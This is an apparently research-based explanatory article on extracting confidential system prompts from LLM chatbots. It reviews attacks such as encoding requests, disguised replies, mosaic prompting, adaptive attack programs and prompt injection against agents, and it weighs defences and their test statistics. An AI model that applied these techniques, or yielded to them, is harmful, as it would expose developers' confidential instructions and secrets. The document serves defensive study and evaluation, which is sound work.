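Many services don't show these probabilities, but some let a customer add a bonus, called a logit bias, to a chosen token. Morris and colleagues showed that an attacker can use the same halving method the passenger used on refunds to find the smallest bonus that makes the token the model's first choice. The size of that bonus shows how far the token was behind the original first choice. Repeating this for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens takes hundreds of thousands of queries.

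*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) removed the need for probabilities by introducing output2prompt, the prompt-stealing program mentioned earlier. The program asks an application four harmless questions, such as what it can be used for, requests 16 answers to each, and infers the prompt from all 64. The questions contain nothing suspicious for an input filter to block, and the answers don't have to quote the prompt.

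When the program reconstructed artificial system prompts written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o rated 99% of the reconstructions as likely to produce similar outputs to the originals. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, the figure was 65.5%. The wording matched much less closely. On BLEU, which scores matching runs of words out of 100, the reconstructions scored 36.8 for the artificial prompts and 6.4 for the real ones. The program was trained on artificial prompts, which probably explains some of the lower scores on real ones.

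Output2prompt tends to write about 200 tokens, whatever the length of the original. It reduced prompts averaging 433 tokens to about 204. The prompts that Johnson collected from consumer chatbots run to thousands of words, so a reconstruction of that length would be a summary at best. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov warn that the program may miss exact examples, or a rule that applies only after the user types a certain keyword. At Northmoor it would probably recover the friendly rail assistant but miss the £80 limit, unless one of the answers mentioned refunds.

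Later programs recover short prompts more accurately. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from many successive output tokens, because information about part of the prompt may not appear until later in the reply. They also reduced the data an attacker must collect for each token. A model calculates all its next-token probabilities from a much shorter list of numbers, so a sample of the probabilities captures the same information as the full set. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that about 4,600 probabilities would be enough, instead of 100,277.

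Their program recovered 51% of ordinary prompts exactly from Llama-2 Chat, but its BLEU score fell from 79 on ordinary prompts to between 8 and 11 on two collections of system prompts. Nazir and colleagues suggest that the models' training discourages them from revealing system prompts. They had also trained the program on a general collection of instructions, and they expect that training it on a large set of real system prompts would help considerably. A provider can block this attack by removing the logit bias option.

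In *PTP* (July 2026), Suhail, Naidu and colleagues reported a program that recovers a prompt from a single reply. They had the target model generate text, reversed the order of the tokens and trained a new model to predict what came before. The program recovered about 65% of 100 test prompts exactly when the target was the very small Qwen3-0.6B, but exact recovery fell to 17% on replies from Llama-2 7B Chat. The team also trained the program on users' prompts of only 25 to 30 tokens.

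Some attackers may have more information than these researchers assumed. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) studies an attacker who has the model's weights as well as its answers. That is a reasonable assumption for some products, because companies such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights and also run public services on them.

There is good evidence that ordinary answers reveal the purpose and general character of a simple system prompt. That may be enough for a competitor who wants to copy a product, because many different prompts can produce similar answers. None of these experiments recovered the exact text of a long commercial system prompt.

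### Two theoretical limits

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its own mathematical framework, that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some input will trigger it, and the chance of triggering it rises with the input's length. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack.

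A simplified example shows how length can help an attacker. Imagine a model's behaviour as a mixture of two characters, one who keeps the prompt secret and one who discloses it, with odds of 1 to 10,000 of getting the discloser. Suppose each sentence of the attack doubles those odds, because it fits a conversation with the discloser better than one with the keeper. After 14 sentences the discloser is more likely than the keeper, and after 20 the odds are over 100 to 1. If a secrecy instruction made disclosure a thousand times less likely at the start, the attacker would need only ten more sentences.

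The example depends on the doubling. If good training makes each sentence less persuasive than the last, the odds may never rise that high, and a service can also limit the length of a message. The condition about probability is easier to meet, because softmax gives every possible next token a probability above zero. There is therefore always some chance that the model will print its prompt, although a service can exclude unlikely tokens when it generates the reply.

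*LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that no filter can perfectly screen a model's output by its meaning, because a user can instruct the model to disguise its answer, for example in a code the filter doesn't know. The paper also shows that this filtering problem can be undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case.

The paper describes another attack, mosaic prompting, in which the user gets several permissible answers and combines them into something the filter should have blocked. The eight questions about refunds work this way. Each reply is appropriate for a help chatbot, but together they reveal the limit. A filter that checks each reply separately would find nothing to block in any of them.

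Neither paper proves that a particular product will leak. The first shows that a successful input exists, but an attacker still has to find it, which could take anywhere from ten messages to ten million. The second rules out a filter that is right in every possible case, but a filter can handle most of the messages that real users send. A company can also avoid judging meaning by allowing only replies from an approved list, but this makes the chatbot much less useful.

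## Laboratory tests with fixed lists of attacks

Experiments can measure how hard it is to find an input that works. In a laboratory, researchers have the true prompt, so they can tell a real leak from an invented one and count failed attempts. The simplest test runs the same fixed list of attacks against every defence and needs few resources.

### Extraction without a defence

Zhang and colleagues published an early test of this kind in 2023 and revised it in 2024. The models they tested are now outdated, but later researchers still use their attacks. They collected 853 test prompts from three sources: 500 task instructions written by a language model, 200 opening messages people had sent to ChatGPT, and 153 descriptions of a role, such as a food critic.

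The team wrote five attack texts by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more, for a total of 105 queries per prompt. To save money on GPT-4, they used only the 15 that worked best on a separate set of practice prompts. A small trained model then compared the replies and estimated how much of the true prompt each contained. The reply with the highest estimate became the attacker's single guess.

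On GPT-4, 86% of these guesses were approximate matches (at least 90% of the tokens, in order) and 63% were exact. The 86% is an average over the three sources, including 76% for the task instructions and 94% for the role descriptions, which look most like real system prompts. Across all 11 models, this average ranged from 68% on Alpaca-7B, a small model, to 95% on the 70B version of Llama-2-chat.

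None of these models had a secrecy instruction or any other defence, so the 86% measures how readily an undefended GPT-4 repeated its prompt.

The team tested defended products by asking four commercial chatbots for their prompts in other languages and translating the replies back into English. Bing Chat, which was instructed not to discuss its prompt, withheld the text when asked in English but produced it in Japanese, probably because an output filter checked for the English wording.

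The researchers could check the prompt they extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet against a version that was already public. The two matched closely, except that the extracted prompt lacked three sentences and had one extra. Extractions in other languages showed the same differences, and the public version was about nine days older, so Anthropic may have edited the prompt in between. The match is good evidence that the method recovers genuine text, but weaker evidence about defences, since the prompt was hardly secret by then.

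### The five-word filter

Zhang and colleagues then built an output filter that returned an empty reply if any five consecutive words in the model's reply matched the system prompt. It reduced the original attack's success rate to 0% on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a version of Vicuna-13B. This result was almost certain, because the attack relied on the model copying the prompt word for word, which produces many five-word matches.

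Next they changed the attack by asking the model to disguise its reply, either by putting a symbol between the words or by shifting every letter along the alphabet, and then reversed the disguise. If Northmoor's chatbot printed its refund rules with a star after every word, the filter would find no five words in a row, but a passenger could still read the rules easily.

The researchers tried this on three models. The ranges cover the three sources of prompts.

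| Model | Prompts recovered with no filter | Prompts recovered through the filter with a disguised reply |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 54–78% | 0–0.2% |
| Vicuna-33B | 85–98% | 24–46% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 92–99.8% | 68–80% |

To leak its prompt past the filter, a model has to recall the prompt accurately and apply an unusual format to every word. Alpaca-7B could often recall the prompt but evidently couldn't do both together. Llama-2-chat-70B could manage the symbols, although none of the three models could apply the letter shift. So the filter worked on Alpaca-7B largely because the model was too weak to follow the attacker's instructions. A developer who replaced Alpaca-7B with a better model would lose most of that protection, even if the filter stayed the same.

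The three models differ in family and training as well as size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability. Capability also mattered much less when there was no filter. Across the 11 models, the correlation between a model's score on a general-knowledge test and the share of its prompts that leaked was 0.28. With so few models, that could easily be chance.

Northmoor could make its filter remove symbols before comparing the texts, but it would also have to anticipate translation, codes and every other disguise. Filtering is much easier if the secret is a short fixed value, such as an access key. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on a filter of this kind.

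### Secrecy instructions that appeared to work

Das and colleagues reached a more encouraging view of secrecy instructions in 2025. They used 1,250 short prompts in several languages, 254 short role descriptions and 200 longer prompts. They used three attacks: breaking the request into steps, giving examples of the answer they wanted, and placing the request between harmless questions.

They scored each reply by its cosine similarity to the true prompt. A program converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the similarity is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. They counted an attack as successful if the reply scored at least 0.9.

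With no defence, between 29% and 99% of prompts leaked, depending on the model, the prompts and the attack. A secrecy instruction reduced this to between 0% and 16.5% on Llama-3 and to zero on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. On Falcon-3, an open model, 1.4% of the multilingual prompts still leaked, but so did 79% of the role descriptions. Das and colleagues call instruction-based defences effective in their discussion but conclude that such defences may not be strong enough, and their results support either statement, depending on the model.

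Most prompts still leaked from Gemma-2, but it may be a special case. The paper's references point to TxGemma, a version Google adapted for drug research, and the extra training may have changed how it handles confidential instructions. The paper also reports the same figure for all three attacks without explaining why, which is another reason for caution.

The team also tested a sandwich defence, which puts safety instructions before and after the system prompt. It kept the leak rate at 6% or less on every model except Gemma-2, where 19% to 68% of prompts leaked. An output filter did better on Gemma-2 and kept leaks below 8% in 42 of the 45 combinations of model, prompts and attack. The three exceptions all involved the role descriptions, and the worst was a 32% leak rate on Llama-3.

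### The same request in another format

Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, began by writing 80 system prompts, each containing something confidential such as a key or an internal policy, for assistants in finance, healthcare and other fields. They asked for the information directly and kept the 46 prompts that revealed nothing, all of which would have passed a developer's test that used only direct requests.

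The researchers then asked for the system prompt in 13 formats, including configuration file formats such as YAML and TOML, and codes such as Base64 and Morse. Another language model judged the replies and counted any fragment, paraphrase or encoded piece as a leak.

Finally, they had a reasoning model rewrite each system prompt once and repeated the attacks. The rewritten version typically listed explicit rules against revealing any part of the secret and stated that secrecy took priority over other requests. The results for YAML and Base64 were:

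| Model | YAML, original wording | YAML, rewritten | Base64, original wording | Base64, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 63% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 85% | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 61% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 54% | 9% | 4% |
| Mistral Small | 66% | 24% | 21% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 77% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Granite 4.0 | 50% | 29% | 26% | 0% |

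The percentages for the last three models fit totals of 29, 30 and 34 prompts, not 46, so they are less certain than the others.

Sahu and colleagues think the models treated the request for YAML as a formatting job and did not recognise it as disclosure. That seems plausible, because converting text into a configuration file is a common office task. Base64 is harder to produce too, since the model has to compute new characters, whereas YAML keeps the original words. Adding one word to the name of a format also made some requests consistently more successful.

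Rewriting the prompt took little work and usually helped, but the benefit depended heavily on the model. It almost eliminated the YAML leaks on Gemini-2.5-flash, while GPT-4.1-mini still leaked in most cases. On Llama-3-8B, attacks using three of the other formats worked slightly better after the rewrite. Changing a prompt's layout can also increase leakage. *PSM* cites a 2024 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which this happened when the instructions were marked off with XML tags, which are machine-readable labels.

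The study focused on models that do little reasoning before they answer, so its percentages may be too high for the leading models of late 2026, which can reason through a request first.

### Why the results disagree

With a secrecy instruction, GPT-4.1 leaked nothing in the tests by Das and colleagues, yet GPT-4.1-mini leaked in 96% of the YAML tests by Sahu and colleagues. The smaller model may well be easier to fool, but the experiments also used different attacks and defined a leak differently.

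In all their attacks, Das and colleagues demanded the exact text of the system prompt, which is what a secrecy instruction tells a model to refuse. Sahu and colleagues asked for the text in a form that the original instructions didn't mention, after removing every system prompt that failed against a direct request.

Suppose a passenger gets the Northmoor chatbot to reveal only that refunds above £80 need proof. Sahu and colleagues would count this as a leak, but Das and colleagues probably wouldn't, because one sentence is unlikely to score 0.9 against the whole prompt. That sentence could still be the most damaging part of the prompt for Northmoor to leak.

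Measures of word overlap can give a wrong extraction a high score and a correct one a low score. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* gives the example of a prompt that tells an AI assistant to read the user's calendar and summarise coming events. A supposed extraction that told the assistant to *refuse* to do these things scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a common measure of this kind, while one with the right meaning in different words scored 27.

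The length of the prompt may matter too. The same study tried an older attack on 150 prompts, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and it extracted the longer, more complex prompts less accurately. Some of the longer prompts also included defences, so length alone may not explain the decline. Das and colleagues believe that short prompts are more vulnerable, but in their tests an undefended GPT-4.1 leaked 63% to 80% of the longer prompts, compared with 29% to 41% of the short role descriptions. Commercial prompts can run to thousands of words, so tests on short prompts are a poor guide to how much of a commercial prompt an attacker could extract.

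The same defence protects less against a more persistent attacker. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a program that chose among 28 hand-designed approaches according to what had worked on the target so far. On four frontier models, a plain secrecy instruction reduced the average similarity between the extracted and true prompts by only 6.0%, while an instruction that described the known types of attack reduced it by 18.4%. These percentages don't measure how many fewer prompts leaked. Because the program adapted its choices but drew them from a fixed list, the test falls between a fixed-list test and an adaptive attack.

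### LeakBench and the cost in usefulness

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called LeakBench that measures both leakage and usefulness, because a defence that makes the chatbot refuse every question would leak nothing but be useless. It has 50 system prompts based on real ones, 200 attacks for each model, and about 5,000 harmless questions. The attacks come from public collections, earlier research and PLeak, a program that searches for effective attack texts. The team tested the same three small open models as in its attention study.

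GPT-4.1 scored each reply to an attack for leakage, from 1 (nothing revealed) to 10 (everything revealed), by comparing it with the true prompt. It also rated the replies to harmless questions from 1 to 10 for quality and for following the system prompt.

The team tested seven published defences. Four only change the text of the prompt, by adding random words, putting a long meaningless passage at the start, planting a fake prompt, or telling the model never to quote more than about 20 words. PromptKeeper checks the output. PromptObfuscation replaces the readable prompt with a soft prompt, and SysVec replaces it with vectors that it adds inside the model's middle layers.

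The table gives the range across the three models. It also includes a plain secrecy instruction and AREA, the team's own defence, which they tested in the same way.

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 5.4–6.0 | 6.0–7.2 |
| Meaningless opening passage | 5.6–5.7 | 6.3–7.4 |
| Fake prompt | 5.3–6.2 | 6.3–7.2 |
| Limit on quotation | 6.1–7.1 | 7.1–7.6 |
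| Secrecy instruction alone | 4.7–6.1 | 6.6–7.6 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.5–5.9 | 4.0–5.6 |
| PromptObfuscation (two models only) | 1.1 | 4.3–5.3 |
| SysVec | 1.1–2.0 | 4.0–4.4 |
| AREA | 1.4–2.1 | 6.3–7.1 |

Defences that add text to the prompt kept the chatbot useful but still allowed many leaks. Replacing the prompt with vectors nearly stopped the leaks but made the answers much worse.

The comparison has no row for an undefended model, although Yang and colleagues list one among their baselines. In their other tests, undefended Llama-3.1-8B scored between 6.1 and 7.5 against four specially designed types of attack and 8.0 against a computer-optimised one. With a secrecy instruction, the same model scored 6.1 on LeakBench. Because the attacks were different, the instruction may have helped considerably or not at all.

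The usefulness scores also lack a comparison with undefended models, so 7.6 may be as good as these small models get without any defence. If so, limiting quotation did not make the answers less useful. The researchers also rated how closely each defended answer matched an undefended one, and the four text-based defences scored between 6.6 and 7.3 out of 10. But a model can answer the same question differently each time, so even two undefended answers might not score 10.

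An average also doesn't show how the leaks are distributed. A leakage score of 5.5 could mean that every attack revealed about half the prompt, or that half the attacks revealed all of it and the rest revealed nothing. The second case is much better for an attacker who can keep trying. Even a low average can include complete leaks. If 1 attack in 100 revealed the whole prompt and the other 99 revealed nothing, the average would be 1.09.

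### Why the stronger defences damaged the answers

PromptKeeper uses a statistical test to detect leaks. It calculates the average probability per token that the model assigns to its reply and compares this with the values for normal replies. If the difference is too large, it treats the reply as a leak and has the model write a new one. In its own tests, *PromptKeeper* (2024) reported that attackers did hardly better than if the model had no system prompt, while the answers remained good.

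PromptKeeper did much worse on LeakBench. On Llama-3.1-8B, its leakage score was 5.9, little better than a secrecy instruction's, and usefulness fell on all three models. Yang and colleagues attribute this to PromptKeeper's assumption that normal replies have similar probabilities. Their harmless questions were open-ended, so the normal replies varied widely, and PromptKeeper mistook more of them for leaks. At Northmoor, a filter trained on timetable answers might treat an unusual but harmless answer about a lost bicycle as a leak.

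*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes PromptObfuscation, in which the developer trains a soft prompt to produce the same answers as the original prompt on a set of sample questions. The weakness is that training checks the soft prompt only on those questions. If none of Northmoor's samples involved a claim above £80, training would do little to preserve the limit.

For LeakBench, Yang and colleagues trained PromptObfuscation on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They used the settings from a case study by PromptObfuscation's developers. Training on questions closer to each application's work might have preserved more of the application's behaviour, so the scores may understate what a careful developer could achieve, though collecting those questions would take more work.

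### AREA

Yang and colleagues designed AREA to avoid this loss by keeping the readable prompt. They train only a soft prompt of eight vectors, which follows a secrecy instruction that includes a set refusal phrase. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

L = L_attention + 0.5 L_refusal + L_usefulness

The attention penalty falls as the secrecy instruction receives more attention relative to the user's message. It is the average of −log(A_def / A_user) over harmless questions, where A_def and A_user are the average attention per token on the instruction and on the message when the model produces its first output token. The refusal penalty is high when the model is unlikely to answer an attack with the set phrase. The usefulness penalty measures how much the defence changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless questions. Without it, the model's answers became incoherent.

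The training used 200 questions from TruthfulQA and only 20 attacks, which GPT-4 had generated for Zhang and colleagues' earlier work. LeakBench includes attacks modelled on that work, so some test attacks probably resembled the training attacks, though the researchers tried to keep the overlap small.

AREA had the best balance of leakage and usefulness on all three models. It leaked slightly more than the soft-prompt methods on most of them but gave much better answers. It also had the best balance on four other models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Its leakage score of 1.4 on Llama-3.1-8B could mean that about 4% of attacks revealed the whole prompt, or that a larger number revealed a little of it. Unlike PromptObfuscation, AREA still gives the model the readable prompt, so a complete leak remains possible.

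The team also tested the defences on three AI agents it had built, programs in which a model can call tools or look up documents. All three worked about as well with AREA as with no defence. PromptObfuscation preserved the behaviour of an agent that mainly played a character, but not of one with many detailed rules. An agent for a business like Northmoor would have more in common with the second.

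Each new system prompt needs its own training run, which took about nine minutes on one powerful graphics processor for the small models. The other two methods took 12 to 39 minutes.

Yang and colleagues also attacked AREA with full knowledge of its design, using Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 30 attacks of each of four kinds. The first kind competed with the secrecy instruction for attention, the second put the request after a long harmless passage, the third asked for encoded text, and the fourth told the model not to begin with the refusal phrase. AREA kept the leakage scores between 1.0 and 1.3.

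Then a program revised the attacks over 100 rounds, with five new attempts in each. When the program could judge its progress only from the chatbot's replies, leakage rose slightly. In a harsher version, the researchers used the true prompt to select the attempts that had revealed the most. The semantic similarity between the reply and the prompt then reached about 0.67. On LeakBench, the average was 0.13 for AREA and 0.68 for the secrecy instruction alone. The 0.67 isn't directly comparable with these averages, because it comes only from selected attempts, but it shows that a defence with a low average can still leak far more in some attempts.

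A real attacker wouldn't have the true prompt and so couldn't select attempts as accurately, but could send more than the 500 queries the program was limited to. Giving the usefulness penalty less weight restored some of the protection. The team chose that setting after seeing the attack succeed, as a developer updating a defence would.

### What a score of zero means

One genuine leak proves that a defence fails, but a fixed list of attacks can't prove that a defence works. In the tests by Das and colleagues, GPT-4.1 leaked none of the 254 role descriptions when given a secrecy instruction. When an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, the upper limit for its true rate is roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which here is 1.2%.

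The limit applies only to further attempts of the same kind, but an attacker will look for attacks that aren't on the researchers' list. The 46 prompts that Sahu and colleagues selected had a leak rate of zero for direct requests, yet the rate for YAML on GPT-4.1-mini was 96%. The five-word filter's perfect score likewise depended on the attacker asking for a plain copy.

Adding YAML requests to the list would fix that omission. But once a list is public, developers can tune their defences to it, so a better score may reflect familiarity with the test.

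A fixed list is still useful for detecting when a defence gets worse. If Northmoor's supplier replaces the model, rerunning the list can reveal that attacks which used to fail now succeed. Even if they all still fail, the new model may be vulnerable to attacks that aren't on the list.

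## Tests with attackers who adapt

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* reports that every attack the researchers compared, including their own, became much less effective when they added a secrecy instruction to the target's prompt. They had expected this, because nobody had designed those attacks to get past a defence. A real attacker who gets a refusal can rewrite the message and try again, so other researchers have tested defences against attackers who do that.

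### A program that learns from refusals

In April 2026, Priyal Deep and colleagues published *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, one of the longest tests of this kind. Six of the seven authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tools. The paper's claims therefore need to be checked against its data.

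The researchers put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. The prompt also contained five ordinary instructions and the chatbot's name. Both the chatbot and the program attacking it ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers switched off the model's built-in safety filters so that the test would measure only the defences they added.

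The tests compared nine configurations, one of which had no defence. Four changed only the prompt, by adding secrecy rules, a sandwich defence, tags around the user's message with an instruction to treat it as data, or a statement that the system prompt had priority over the user. One used an input filter, which combined a list of forbidden patterns with a second model that screened each message. Another used an output filter, which blocked any reply containing text copied from the system prompt. The last two combined all the prompt changes with the input filter, and one of them also used the output filter.

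The attacking program sent ten messages per round, each in a separate conversation. A script scored every reply from 0 to 1, giving 0.30 for each secret, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the prompt. The program kept the five highest-scoring messages and rewrote them for the next round. It also avoided wordings the chatbot had refused and tried approaches it had rarely used from a library of more than 40. In one case, a request disguised as a programming task extracted a fragment of the instructions and scored 0.10. The program then added a reason why the task needed the real secrets, which raised the score to 0.95.

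The undefended chatbot revealed its whole prompt in the ninth round. Five defences lasted longer, but all eventually allowed a score of at least 0.9, which normally means all three secrets leaked.

| Defence | Round in which it broke | Messages sent by the end of that round |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 39 | 390 |
| Secrecy rules | 49 | 490 |
| Tags around the user's message | 84 | 840 |
| Priority for the system prompt | 247 | 2,470 |
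| Sandwich defence | 277 | 2,770 |

The order is less certain than it looks, because the paper reports only one long run for each of these defences. If two defences were equally strong, with the same small chance of breaking in every round, one would still last at least five times as long as the other in about a third of such single-run comparisons. The table is good evidence that all five can break, but it only weakly supports ranking a sandwich defence above a secrecy rule.

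The scoring also helped the program somewhat, because the script had the true secrets. A passenger who got the Northmoor chatbot to print something like an access key couldn't be sure it was real. This help was probably small, though, because the passenger could still see that the reply contained some kind of key.

Deep and colleagues also attacked three undefended models with their normal safety settings on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 revealed everything within 10 rounds. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score, when it revealed all three secrets in one reply. Each model generated the attacks against itself, so Claude may have been a harder target, a weaker attacker or both. Zheng and colleagues' program, which also learns from replies, extracted text from all 41 commercial models it tried, and in each case the text passed the program's own consistency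 test.

### The arithmetic of repetition

In a first test of 25 rounds, the sandwich defence leaked once in 250 messages (0.4%). The leak scored 0.05, so it was only a short fragment of the instructions. A developer who stopped testing there might have thought the defence was almost perfect.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is therefore

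1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.4%, the chance of at least one leak is 50% after 173 attempts, 63% after 250, and 98% after 1,000. Halving the leak rate to 0.2% only doubles the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance, to about 346, which makes little difference to an attacker who automates them.

Real attempts are not independent, and merely repeating a failed message may achieve much less than the formula predicts. Learning has the opposite effect, because *p* rises as the attacker discovers what works. The formula then has to use a separate probability for each attempt:

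1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

A short test estimates only the first few of these probabilities. Over its full run of 277 rounds, the sandwich defence leaked in 3.8% of attempts, or about 105 times. A developer extrapolating from the early rate of 0.4% would have predicted about 11. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If the rate had been 3.8% from the start, the chance of at most one leak in 250 messages would have been less than one in a thousand.

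The leaks also became more serious. In each long run, scores stayed near zero for many rounds and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. Part of this jump is due to the scoring, because all three secrets were in the same prompt and a message that gets the model to print it reveals them together. Still, a developer watching the scores would have had little warning.

Deep and colleagues warn that a test of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Their results suggest that even 100 rounds may be too few, since two of the five defences broke much later.

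### Whether output filters hold

The paper's main recommendation is an output filter. The researchers tested two configurations, the filter alone and all the defences combined. They ran each three times for 500 rounds and recorded no leaks. Each run had 5,000 attacks, which makes 30,000 in total. They report 15,000, which seems to be the figure for each configuration.

The filter blocked replies that copied text from the system prompt, and the scoring script counted copied text, so both could miss the same leak. If the chatbot had spelled out the token with a hyphen between the characters, the filter would have let the reply through and the script would have scored it as zero. The researchers acknowledge that both methods miss paraphrases and encoded replies.

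This weakness also affected how the program learned. It kept the messages that scored well, but a message that extracted a secret in disguise would have scored nothing, so the program would probably have discarded it. The scoring therefore did little to favour the kind of attack most likely to beat the filter. The result shows that the filter stopped plain copies of the secret, including those that a clever message had got the model to print.

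A 2024 contest at a machine-learning security conference is a better test of disguised replies, although its models, GPT-3.5 and the 70B version of Llama-2, are now old. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams first defended a random six-character secret in a system prompt and then attacked one another's defences. Each team could write protective instructions and add two output filters, a short program and a language model. The organisers rejected defences that made the chatbot useless for ordinary questions, leaving 44 defences.

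The attackers had unlimited practice on each defence, using random secrets, before making a limited number of scored attempts. They held 137,063 conversations in total, and each of the 44 defences was broken by at least one team. Only 5,461 conversations, or 4%, succeeded. Thirty of the 65 attacking teams never extracted a secret.

The three winning defence teams put fake secrets in the prompt and used filters to remove the real one. Some filters also looked for encoded copies or for letters printed one at a time. Attackers responded by collecting the fakes and telling the model to ignore them. When a filter changed capital letters to lowercase, they had the model describe each character instead of printing it normally. One filter let attackers check a guess without using one of the ten they were allowed, because the reply looked different when it contained the real secret.

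Attackers also benefited from longer conversations. Attackers sent four or more messages in about 15% of the successful conversations, compared with about 6% of the failed ones. Deep and colleagues tested only single messages, so their results leave out this advantage.

Attackers in the contest could recover even a short random string, which ought to be the easiest kind of secret to filter. The contest doesn't give a failure rate for filters, because not every team had to use one. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that the attacker can keep trying, while "the filter cannot be updated constantly".

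Nayan and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared their detector, AdvGuard, with other defences. They ran two attack programs, PLeak and LeakAgent, against four small open models. The programs recovered the full prompt as an unbroken passage in 74% to 98% of cases without a defence, and still did so in 9% to 33% with a filter that removed leaked text from the replies. The researchers standardised the text before comparing it, which may explain how full copies got past the filter.

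A filter that looks for exact matches applies the same rule whatever a message says, which is an important strength. But the model can get past it by disguising what it reveals, as with Zhang and colleagues' five-word filter. Deep and colleagues suggest adding a second check that judges the meaning of a reply, though they accept that such a check can't be fully predictable.

For Northmoor, an output filter would help stop its chatbot from printing an access key by mistake, but it would do little to keep the £80 refund limit secret. Blocking every reply that contains "80" would also block replies about an 80-minute journey, and a passenger could still find the limit by asking yes-or-no questions. Deep and colleagues saw something similar when their program used changes in the chatbot's refusals to infer information about a secret.

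### Several defences together

According to the same paper's abstract, "Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke." This is true of the defences tested individually, but the combined defence without an output filter did much better.

In 5,000 attacks, that combination leaked 23 times, and its highest score was 0.10. Revealing one secret in plain form would have scored 0.30, so none of the three ever appeared that way. The paper's later claim of complete disclosure in all nine configurations contradicts its own results for this configuration and for the two with an output filter.

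One likely reason is that an attack had to get past every layer with the same message. A request placed inside a long story might make the model stop following a priority rule, but the screening model might still detect it. If two layers each missed one attack in 100, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 would get past both. In practice the mistakes overlap, especially when the layers use the same model, so more attacks get through.

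The result is still less reassuring than it looks, because the same scoring script would have missed a disguised secret here too. The paper also reports no test with harmless messages, so the combined defence might often refuse legitimate questions.

*Gandalf the Red* (2025), by Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, examines the balance between an application's security and its usefulness. It uses data from Gandalf, an online game from the company Lakera in which players try to extract a password from a chatbot. Players see whether an attempt worked and then change their approach, and an attack succeeds only if it produces the password. The study found that three strategies improved the balance: restricting what the application does, combining several defences, and using defences that adapt.

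Some companies can restrict their application more easily than others. Northmoor's chatbot can refuse to write computer code because passengers don't need it. This blocks attacks disguised as programming tasks, which worked against Gemini. A general assistant would lose many of its users if it did the same.

### Twelve defences against other attacks

The broadest test of adaptive attacks, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), covers jailbreaks and prompt injection but not prompt extraction. The researchers attacked 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

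The attacks all followed the same cycle of proposing a message, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and using them to write new ones. The researchers ran this cycle in four ways:

- A gradient method used the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. The researchers found such methods unreliable and tried this one on only one defence.
- A reinforcement-learning method trained the attacking model itself. It had five tries per session and ran 32 sessions for each example, and the training rewarded what had worked.
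- A search method asked a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, with feedback from the target's replies and from a second model that rated progress. It stopped after 800 queries.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers tested most of the prompt injection defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and a calendar. The attacker hides text in something the assistant reads to try to make the assistant take an unwanted action. Two defences relied only on prompting. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and the version of the sandwich defence they tested repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

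The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the search. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama that its developers trained to resist prompt injection.

| Model | No defence: fixed / search | Spotlighting: fixed / search | Sandwich: fixed / search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
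| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |

Nasr and colleagues report that the fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time and the search more than 95% of the time. The 1% comes from spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model that already resisted most of the fixed attacks without spotlighting. On Gemini, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time even with spotlighting, so a developer would have seen a problem before trying the search.

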